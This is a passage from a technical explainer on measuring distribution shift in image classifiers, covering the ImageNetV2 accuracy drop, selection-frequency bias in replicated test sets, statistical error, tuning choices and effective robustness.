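The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which tuning on the old test images inflated the score. The second is the *distribution gap*, the effect of any systematic difference between the two collections. The third is the *generalization gap*, which is only sampling error because nobody had tuned a model on the new images.

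Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 new images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most about ±1 point, and even a 99.99% interval is at most about ±2.

A single model's scores cannot separate the other two gaps, but comparing many older and later models can help. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. Suppose an old model and a later one would both score 70% on unlimited data from P, but tuning has raised the later one's score to 75% on the old test images. Its lead would disappear on new images. If this were true across dozens of models, their rankings would change and the gains of recent years would shrink. On ImageNetV2, the later models kept their lead, and the better models generally lost slightly less accuracy.

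Stable rankings cannot rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. A further experiment makes that unlikely. They moved the validation images into the training set, held out 50,000 training images instead, and retrained ResNet-50, repeating this for five different groups of held-out images. The correct class was among the model's five best guesses for 92.5% of the original validation images and about 92.6% of each held-out group, but only 84.7% of ImageNetV2. A design tuned to the quirks of the validation images should have done worse on the held-out groups. Three CIFAR-10 models gave similar results. (The held-out images are not perfectly fresh, since researchers also favour designs that fit the training images well.)

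The remaining distribution gap could come from unfamiliar images or from harder ones. In a small mixed-to-test comparison on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG model and tested it on the rest of the new set. Its accuracy was 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. A gain of at most half a point, against a raw drop of more than 8 points, suggests that the new images are mainly harder. The new images made up only 2% of the mixture, so adding more might have helped more, although a similar share raised accuracy by 12 points on Camelyon17.

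### How matching on a noisy measure makes a test set harder

ImageNetV2 is surprisingly harder than the original test set, even though its measured selection frequency was slightly higher. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this to the matching step in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and the same estimate implies a different true frequency depending on the pool the image came from.

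In this invented example, each worker selects a clear image with probability 90% and an unclear one with probability 50%. The old test set has 1,000 images, of which 80% are clear. The candidate pool has 10,000 unfiltered images, of which 20% are clear. Two workers look at each image, and the collector draws new images to match the workers' results on the old set. The table gives the expected numbers of clear and unclear images.

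| Workers who selected the image | Old set: clear, unclear | Pool: clear, unclear | New set: clear, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 648, 50 | 1,620, 2,000 | 312, 386 |
| One | 144, 100 | 360, 4,000 | 20, 224 |
| Neither | 8, 50 | 20, 2,000 | 1, 57 |
| Total | 800, 200 | 2,000, 8,000 | 333, 667 |

Nearly all the images that both workers selected in the old set are clear, but more than half of those in the pool are unclear images that both workers selected by chance. The old and new sets have the same measured selection frequency, 82%, but new workers looking at both would select 82% of the old images and 63% of the new ones. A model that is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of unclear ones would score 84% on the old set and 70% on the new one, although neither the model nor either kind of image has changed.

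More workers reduce the bias but do not remove it. With ten workers per image, the new set in this example would be 65% clear and the model would lose about 4 points.

Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in the old set, and n workers judge each image, then the matched set has the distribution

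n/(n + α + β) · (old set) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · (pool)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new set is distributed as if 29% of it had come directly from the unfiltered pool.

The readings used for matching cannot reveal the problem, because the collector chose the images to make those readings agree. Engstrom and colleagues therefore showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the new study accepted only workers with good records. They also found signs of the bias in the 2019 data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' answers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

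They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the original set's selection frequencies, much like the reweighting by group described earlier, and recalculated the drop.

| Selection frequencies used | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| As measured by the 40 workers | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for small samples (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| True frequencies estimated with a statistical model | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

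By the last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from the difference in selection frequency. That estimate assumes particular shapes for the distributions, but it changed little when Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of parameters. The 5.7-point estimate relies on fewer assumptions but is probably too high, because even 40 workers give a noisy measure.

Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the collection process. Some workers select images more freely than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The original images also passed two panels of workers several years apart, while the new ones passed only the later panel.

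Engstrom and colleagues' results support Recht and colleagues' view that the new images are harder. They weaken the claim that classifiers generalize poorly even to a careful copy of their test set, because the copy differed in the property that its makers had tried to match. They also weaken one argument that overfitting didn't cause the drop in accuracy, since after correction it was no longer clear that better models lost less accuracy. The stable rankings and the retraining experiment are still good evidence against overfitting as the cause.

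### People do equally well on both sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether people also find ImageNetV2 harder. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have one official label, so three of the researchers first reviewed the predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images and recorded every valid label. Five of the researchers then trained on other ImageNet images and classified 2,000 shuffled images, half from the original ImageNet set and half from ImageNetV2. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

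| | Original | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded scores. Each of the five people's scores on the two sets differed by at most a point, while all the models lost 5 to 8 points. Three of the five had seen the images during the first review, at least six months earlier, but the other two had not and did just as well.

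Shankar and colleagues conclude that small shifts are a real problem for neural networks. Their result shows that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets, so the ImageNetV2 images must contain enough information to identify the objects, but the two sets may still differ in how hard they are to learn. The five participants had a labelling guide and 100 example photographs per class, and typically took 26 seconds per image. An odd camera angle that leads a hurried crowd worker to pass over an image might not trouble them. That would explain how ImageNetV2 can have a lower selection frequency but the same human accuracy. Testing whether a network could also learn to do equally well would take a large training set collected in the same way as ImageNetV2, which has only 10,000 images.

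### Labels explain part of the drop

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute a substantial part of the ImageNetV2 drop to images with several valid labels, where a model can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. When they gave each of 315 models as many guesses per image as the image had valid labels, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 narrowed substantially.

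Shankar and colleagues estimated that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. That difference alone could explain at most 4.4 points of the drop, and only for a model that was always right on single-label images and always wrong on the others. For multiple labels to explain more, models would also have to do worse on ImageNetV2's multi-label images than on the original ones, perhaps because the new images are more cluttered. Shankar and colleagues still found drops of 5 to 8 points when they accepted any valid label, so multiple labels explain at most part of the drop.

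Wrong labels also affect the scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models averaged 23% accuracy on these images, but 45% on the ones whose labels proved correct. Images with wrong labels accounted for 49% of the 36 models' errors on the full group, even though Recht and colleagues had reviewed every image by hand. This matters when the hardest images are used to test robustness. Wrong labels do not explain the drop on ImageNetV2, because the original set has many too (about 12%, according to Volkov and colleagues), and only a difference between the sets would lower one score relative to the other.

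### Checking that two test sets match

Only a benchmark's creators can use the best solution, which is to split their images at random into two test sets and keep one hidden for several years, as Recht and colleagues recommend. The two sets then have the same distribution, so any drop in accuracy on the hidden set beyond sampling error is due to reuse of the public one. Anyone who has to collect new images later can make four checks.

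1. **Compare the collection steps.** Use the same source, search terms, instructions and duplicate removal for both sets, and have the same annotators judge a shuffled mixture of old and new images. If the sets are matched on a measured quantity, measure it again afterwards with new annotators. This check can miss undocumented choices by the original collectors, and it cannot undo the extra filtering that the old images have already been through.

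2. **Train a classifier to tell the sets apart.** Recht and colleagues trained networks to distinguish old CIFAR-10 images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% interval that included 50%. But a cruder method does better. The weakest model in the table of drops is right on 83.3% of old images and 67.9% of new ones. Guessing "old" whenever it labels an image correctly and "new" whenever it doesn't would be right 57.7% of the time on an equal mixture. The networks had only 3,200 training images and evidently missed a real difference. A high score can also mislead, because the classifier may have picked up something harmless, such as a change in file compression.

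3. **Audit the labels of both sets.** The same people should check random samples from each, without knowing which set an image came from. Results from separate audits are not comparable. Shankar and colleagues' first review found several valid labels on 18% of the original images, while *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found them on 48% of ImageNetV2, a far bigger difference than the 30.0% and 34.4% above. Both sets also need the same rule for doubtful images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) discarded 3,163 of the 50,000 original validation images because no label survived its review, and doing that to only one set would probably make it easier. Even a careful audit can miss errors that need expert knowledge, such as confusions between dog breeds, and it says nothing about correctly labelled images that are simply harder.

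4. **Measure human accuracy on both sets.** Small samples can miss a difference of several points. Someone who is right 95% of the time and labels 1,000 images from each set has a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference. Recht and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10 was smaller. Nine students labelled the hardest 500 old images and the hardest 115 new ones, and averaged 0.8 points better on the new ones, but with only 115 images each student's score could be off by 8 points or more. A larger sample would still miss anything that makes images harder for models but not for people, as seems to have happened with ImageNetV2.

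## Tuning, repeated runs and statistical error

The drop on ImageNetV2 was far too large to come from chance in which images Recht and colleagues happened to draw. Many other gaps are smaller, rest on data from only a few sources, or come from a single training run that might give a different result if repeated. These steps produce a gap with its uncertainty:

1. Choose the tuning data and the rule for picking settings before scoring anything on the Q test set.
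2. Train each model several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines random choices such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.
3. For every run, save whether the model got each test example right, and which domain the example came from.
4. Calculate the gap within each run if one model supplies both scores, then average over the runs.
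5. Estimate the standard error, matching up any examples or domains that the two scores share. If the conclusion is meant to cover new domains, resample whole domains.
6. Report the gap with its interval and the numbers of examples, domains and runs.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

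### Separate test sets

If a model's true accuracy is a, each test image scores 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of a(1 − a). The average over n independent images has a variance of a(1 − a)/n. When the P and Q test sets contain different images, their errors are independent and the variances add, so the standard error of the raw drop is

√[a_P(1 − a_P)/n_P + a_Q(1 − a_Q)/n_Q]

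ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 63.3% on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images, a drop of 12.8 points. The two scores have standard errors of 0.19 and 0.48 points, which give the drop a standard error of 0.52 and a 95% margin of error of about 1.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so adding more ImageNet validation images could reduce the drop's standard error to 0.48 at best.

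### The same examples before and after a change

ImageNet-C contains damaged copies of the original test images, so the two scores are not independent. An image that is hard to recognise when clean is usually hard in fog too. Write h for the share of answers that turn from right to wrong and r for the share that turn from wrong to right. An image adds 1 to the drop if its answer turns wrong, −1 if it turns right and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is h − r, which is the drop, and the average of their squares is h + r. The variance of the drop is therefore

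[h + r − (h − r)²] / n

Suppose accuracy on 10,000 images falls from 80% to 73%, with h = 0.10 and r = 0.03. The standard error is √(0.1251/10,000), or 0.35 points. The formula for separate test sets would give 0.60 points. Separate sets would need about 28,500 images each to be as precise.

The two accuracies alone are not enough for this calculation, which is a good reason to save every answer. A fall from 80% to 73% is compatible with any r from 0 to 0.20, so the standard error could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.68 points.

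The formula also applies when two models are tested on the same examples, as they are for the shift cost and the mixed-to-test gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever possible in such comparisons. For the shift cost, h is the share of Q examples that only the Q-trained model gets right, and r is the share that only the P-trained model gets right. The raw drops of two models can be compared by taking the difference between the models on each example, averaging it separately over the P and Q test sets, and adding the variances of the two averages.

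Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used 44 image classifiers to measure how much pairing helps. They altered images digitally and also used two existing datasets of images that other researchers had photographed from a screen or a print. Conditions are "mild" if the models' average accuracy stayed at 40% or more and "extreme" if it fell below 20%. The last column follows from the one before it, because the standard error is the square root of the variance.

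| Change | Answers that turned wrong or right, % | Paired variance as a share of unpaired | Approximate cut in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital corruption | 13.9 | 0.32 | 43% |
| Screen, mild | 16.0 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Print, mild | 32.3 | 0.71 | 16% |
| Screen, extreme | 80.4 | 0.95 | 3% |
| Print, extreme | 85.4 | 0.98 | 1% |

Pairing hardly helps under extreme conditions, because the model gets almost every answer wrong whether or not it recognised the original image.

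Photographing screens and prints is slow, so Wei and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which images to photograph. They ranked the images a model had classified correctly by the probability it gave the correct class, averaged over 18 digital corruptions. Testing the 20% with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the model's confidence on the original image instead found 58% and 36%. Either ranking helps find failures, but the failure rate in a sample chosen this way would greatly overstate the drop in accuracy for images in general.

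### Thousands of images from one hospital

The formulas so far treat every example as independent. The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 patches, which would give its 70.3% accuracy a standard error of only 0.16 points. But the patches come from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a patient, a stain and a scan. If each group has m examples, and the model's results on two examples from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

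1 + (m − 1)ρ

With about 8,500 patches per slide, a correlation of just 0.05 between patches from the same slide would raise the standard error to 3.2 points. The 85,054 patches would then be about as informative as 200 independent ones.

All ten slides also come from one hospital. Adding slides from that hospital would improve the estimate for it but would not show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The dataset has only two hospitals outside the training set, where accuracy was 84.9% and 70.3%. If these were a random sample of hospitals, the estimated average across hospitals would be 77.6%, and the standard 95% interval for a sample of two would extend 93 points either way. But Koh and colleagues did not pick them at random. They chose one because its slides looked unusual and used the other for tuning. The results therefore give almost no information about accuracy at the average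 hospital.

Text benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a passage. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction matters less when groups are small. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested speech recognition on 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers, and resampling by speaker changed their intervals by only 3 or 4%.

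Resampling by domain works as follows:

1. From the D test domains, draw D at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every example from each domain drawn.
3. Recalculate the whole gap, using the same draw for both models if they share a test set. If P and Q have different domains, draw from each separately.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

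Resampling whole domains with replacement also works for scores such as macro F1 that have no simple formula for the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this with groups of related questions. With very few domains the interval tends to be too narrow (five domains allow only 126 different draws), and it is better to list the score for each domain.

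Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Repeated training runs

On Camelyon17's test hospital, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in their seeds. One run might easily score 64% and another 77%. That full spread matters to a hospital that installs a single model, but a researcher comparing training methods can average over runs, and the average of ten has a standard error of 6.4/√10, or 2.0 points.

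The mixed-to-test gap on Camelyon17 is less certain than either average. The mixed-trained models scored 82.9% with a standard deviation of 9.8, and the ordinary ones scored 71.0% on the same slides with a standard deviation of 6.3. With ten runs of each, the 11.9-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 and a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points. That interval accounts for the randomness of training but not the choice of slides. If Koh and colleagues had trained each model only once, the gap would have had a standard deviation of almost 12 points and, assuming roughly normal variation, about a 15% chance of having the wrong sign.

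Some variation between runs is just test-set noise, because two equally good models will get different images right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed how to remove it. If a share eᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, then

variance in true accuracy ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance in test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and applied this formula. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan generally found more variation on the shifted test sets and did not know why. A single run can therefore be enough to estimate the unshifted score but not the shifted one.

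Ginjala and colleagues found a much larger contrast when they adapted a speech-recognition model to audiobook recordings with six seeds. The models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The model with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so choosing a run by its unshifted score would have given a worse result on Common Voice than choosing at random.

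A larger test set does not reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues nearly quadrupled their set of accented recordings, the sampling interval for the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. The seed had much less influence on most measures after they more than doubled the training audio and made it more varied by including harder recordings.

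### Gaps that appear without a shift

A worst-group score is the lowest of several noisy numbers, so it tends to be below the average even if every group is equally easy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 16 groups, and each group has 200 test examples. The standard error for one group is 2.1 points, and the lowest of 16 scores will on average be about 1.8 standard errors below the true value. The worst group will score about 86%, which is a 4-point gap with no shift. With 2,000 examples per group, the gap would be just over 1 point. One remedy is to find the worst group using half of the test data and score it on the other half.

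Worst-group scores also vary more between training runs than average scores do. On CivilComments, the standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for worst-group accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues found that the error rate for Black speakers, which was the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points across six seeds. The usual 95% interval for one run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

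Low percentiles have the same bias. The 65.4% baseline given earlier for Amazon's 10th-percentile reviewer assumes that every reviewer has a true accuracy of 71.9%. With 75 reviews each, their measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of √(0.719 × 0.281/75), or 5.2 points.

Chance alone would thus produce a gap of about 6.5 points, but subtracting that from the observed 18.1 would remove too much, because independent sources of variation add as variances. With unlimited reviews per person, roughly 17 of the 18 points would remain. If reviewers' true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 13 points and the true 10th percentile is about 55%.

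### Which data to tune on

Developers pick settings such as the learning rate by comparing scores on validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for models that face new domains, and described three ways to pick these settings.

| Method | Which settings it picks | What it assumes |
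|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Those with the highest accuracy on held-out examples pooled from the training domains | Test examples resemble training examples |
| Leave one domain out | Those with the highest average accuracy on each training domain when the model trains on the others | Training and test domains come from the same wider population |
| Test-domain validation, or "oracle" | Those with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain | Labelled Q data are available |

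Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the oracle as a valid way to run a benchmark, because a developer with free access to Q could simply train on it. They limited the oracle to 20 settings per training method and did not let it decide when to stop training. They also argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since differences in tuning can otherwise look like differences in robustness. In their tests, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods.

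WILDS tunes on shifted data from domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Koh and colleagues found that tuning this way gave similar or slightly better shifted scores than tuning on held-out P data. The choice of tuning data can change the raw drop considerably.

| Dataset | Tuned on P: P to P, P to Q | Raw drop | Tuned on other shifted data: P to P, P to Q | Raw drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
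| Camelyon17 | 98.7, 65.8 | 32.9 | 93.2, 70.3 | 22.9 |
| iWildCam | 47.2, 29.8 | 17.4 | 47.0, 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Py150 | 75.6, 67.9 | 7.7 | 75.4, 67.9 | 7.5 |

On Camelyon17, tuning on shifted data reduced the drop by 10 points, but 5.5 of those points came from a lower score on P. The other 4.5 came from a higher score on Q, and that gain could be chance, since its standard error is about 2.5 with ten runs per tuning method. The 1.2-point gain on iWildCam is no more conclusive. So the evidence that WILDS's method picks better models is weak, though the method clearly affects the size of the drop.

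More recent evidence does not favour tuning on omitted domains either. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image datasets and tested it unchanged on two others, which had 14 test domains in total. The rule kept the 16 of 64 combinations of settings with the best pooled validation scores. It then picked the one with the highest average accuracy on omitted training domains, after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. Compared with pooled validation alone, the rule improved accuracy by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five test domains and worse on nine, even though all 14 of its choices had looked more robust on the training domains.

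Zaveri trained each chosen model five times. To calculate the interval, Zaveri averaged the five runs for each test domain and then resampled the domains, rather than treating the results as 70 independent observations. One possible reason for the disappointing result is that omitting a domain also changes the training data. With three training domains, each validation model learns from only two, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three.

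Developers often miss better settings. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), many trained models had over 90% accuracy on shifted digits, but validation on an omitted training domain failed to select them. This helps explain the appeal of tuning on the test domain, which *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) and *PEER pressure* (2025) both did. *Moment Alignment* (2025) gives results for both kinds of tuning but puts those from test-domain tuning in the main text, on the grounds that few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on some data from its intended setting. That is probably true, but a practitioner with labelled Q data could also train on some of it, so a fair baseline should be allowed to do the same.

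Choosing settings on the test examples themselves adds a further error. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be almost 2 points too high on average. A separate validation sample from Q avoids this.

To estimate the performance gap caused by the shift, it is best to tune each model on validation data from its own training distribution and try the same number of settings for both. Tuning the P-trained model on Q gives it some of the information it is supposed to lack, which makes the gap look smaller. Reusing the P-trained model's settings for the Q-trained model has a similar effect, because other settings might suit the Q-trained model better. Koh and colleagues reused settings in this way and acknowledge that their gaps are slightly too small as a result.

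The hyperparameter search is partly random, so retraining only the final models with new seeds does not capture all of the uncertainty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. A smaller project could repeat the search only for its main comparison.

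## Comparing models that start from different accuracies

A new training method usually changes a model's overall accuracy as well as its robustness, which makes it hard to compare with older methods. In the earlier example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, even though its accuracy drops more. To tell which is unusually robust, a researcher needs to know, for each model, what an ordinary model with the same unshifted score would get on Q.

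### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues estimate this from a group of ordinary models. They plot each model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P and fit a curve, β, which gives the expected shifted score for any unshifted score. The *effective robustness* of a model f is the distance between its actual shifted score and the curve:

ρ(f) = A_Q(f) − β(A_P(f))

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero. *Relative robustness* compares a model f′, made with some robustness method, with the model f that the same developer would have had without it:

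τ(f′) = A_Q(f′) − A_Q(f)

Taori and colleagues fit the curve by converting both accuracies to logits and drawing a straight line. The logit of an accuracy a is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln[a/(1 − a)]. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages tends to fit poorly near the top, whereas logits have no limits. Logits also stretch the scale near 100%, where each point gained removes a larger share of a model's errors. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of them.

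For an illustration, take the baseline

logit(A_Q) = logit(A_P) − 0.5

Subtracting 0.5 from the logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 2.4 to 1, an accuracy of 70.8%.

| Model | Unshifted score | Shifted score | Raw drop | Expected shifted score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 75 | 5 | 70.8 | +4.2 |
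| Second | 90 | 76 | 14 | 84.5 | −8.5 |

On this baseline, the expected drop is 9.2 points for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and 5.5 points for one that starts at 90%. A smaller drop in a more accurate model therefore doesn't show that it is more robust.

A method can have positive effective robustness and still not be useful. Suppose the first model is a modified version of an ordinary one that scored 90% on P and 84.5% on Q. The modification gained 4.2 points of effective robustness, but it lowered accuracy on Q, for a relative robustness of −9.5 points. Anyone working with Q would be better off with the original.

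Effective robustness largely removes the effect of difficulty, because the baseline models are evaluated on the same two test sets and a hard Q lowers their scores too. It does not measure how much accuracy a model loses by not being trained on Q. A model exactly on the line fitted to the baseline models may still score far below one trained on Q, if the baseline models do too.

### The ImageNet results of 2020

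Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, seven of them natural shifts. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set without a robustness method. The other models included 86 that used a robustness method and 30 that were trained on much more data.

Among the standard models, a linear fit predicted shifted scores from unshifted scores almost perfectly on ImageNetV2. Its r², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding. The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 0.83 on another set of frames whose classes matched ImageNet's less well.

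Most of the robustness methods left models close to the line on these natural shifts. More training data helped in several cases, but only slightly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. An EfficientNet trained on 300 million Google images had 1.1, so its accuracy fell 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same Google images had −0.2. The standard error of a score on ImageNetV2 is up to 0.5 points, so the smallest of these differences could be partly due to chance.

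When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, or on 1/8 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. The amount of data evidently did not determine effective robustness. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may explain why some larger datasets helped.

Adversarially trained models show why both measures are necessary. In two tests that used short video clips, the unshifted score came from one frame and the shifted score from whichever nearby frame the model did worst on. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness, calculated for versions of ResNet-50, averaged −8.5 and −0.7. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, but an ordinary ResNet-50 was right more often on the worst frames.

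The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, close to the 10.7-point rise in its shifted score, because it hardly changed the unshifted score. One adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness, so it was a real improvement. Models with extra training data reached 29.1 points.

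These figures describe models available in 2020, and the conclusion that extra data brings only small gains on natural shifts is out of date. CLIP and other models trained on captioned web images have since shown much larger effective robustness on several ImageNet shifts, though the amount depends on which unshifted test set is used.

There is also newer evidence that the training method can matter. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn what the inputs in each class look like and choose the class that fits best. The generative classifiers had better shifted or worst-group accuracy on all five datasets tested. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were also more accurate on unshifted data and stayed on the same line as the ordinary classifiers. On other datasets, they were above the line, and their unshifted accuracy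 was no better or was worse.

### How widely the trend holds

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They used the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale. The table gives some of their fits.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
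|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later satellite photographs, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-generated images | The same objects with changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
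| iWildCam, after training on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The last fit is too loose to judge a single model by, but most of the others are tight, even though the models vary widely. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or using between 1% and 80% of the training data moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues found the same on several of the other shifts, including FMoW.

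Training on other data first sometimes changed the line. Networks trained on ImageNet before FMoW or CIFAR-10 were more accurate but stayed on the usual line, while those trained on ImageNet before iWildCam followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that the variety of angles in ImageNet photographs may help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

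Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 and its re-collection, without training them on either. These classifiers had a smaller accuracy gap between the two sets than models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the new images. The researchers infer that the usual drop comes partly from fitting CIFAR-10 too closely and partly from the new images being harder for current methods. This comparison only roughly separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new images, because the classifiers had different training data.

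### A Gaussian explanation

Miller and colleagues show that a straight line can arise in a simple case. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers, scattered around the point yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ and answers with the sign of the total, θ·x. That total is normally distributed, so the classifier's accuracy is

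A_P = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Now let the shift scale the centre μ by a factor k, move it a distance m in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by r. Applying the inverse of Φ, which is the probit, to the new accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(A_Q) = (k/r) · Φ⁻¹(A_P) + (m/(rσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is close to zero, typically shrinking in proportion to 1/√d. This leaves a straight line with slope k/r, whatever method produced the weights. For example, with k = 0.7 and r = 1, a classifier that scores 80% on P should score 72% on Q, and one that scores 90% on P should score 82% on Q.

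The derivation also shows when the line would not hold. An adversary who knows the weights can choose a direction that is not perpendicular to them. Extra training data may contain information about the direction, which would let a model rise above the line. The line can also fail to hold if the shift changes the shape of the scatter and not just its size.

Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The R² was only 0.44 for noise that was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images. The theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes, so it can't explain the results for deep networks by itself, but the prediction could easily have failed.

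### Where the trend fails

**Camelyon17.** Miller and colleagues found no clear line on the tumour-slide dataset. Among models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. They suspected that the spread was partly because patches from the same slide are similar, and tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. The scatter increased much more when they did this in the test set than in the training set. This fits the earlier calculation that the 85,054 test patches may carry as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

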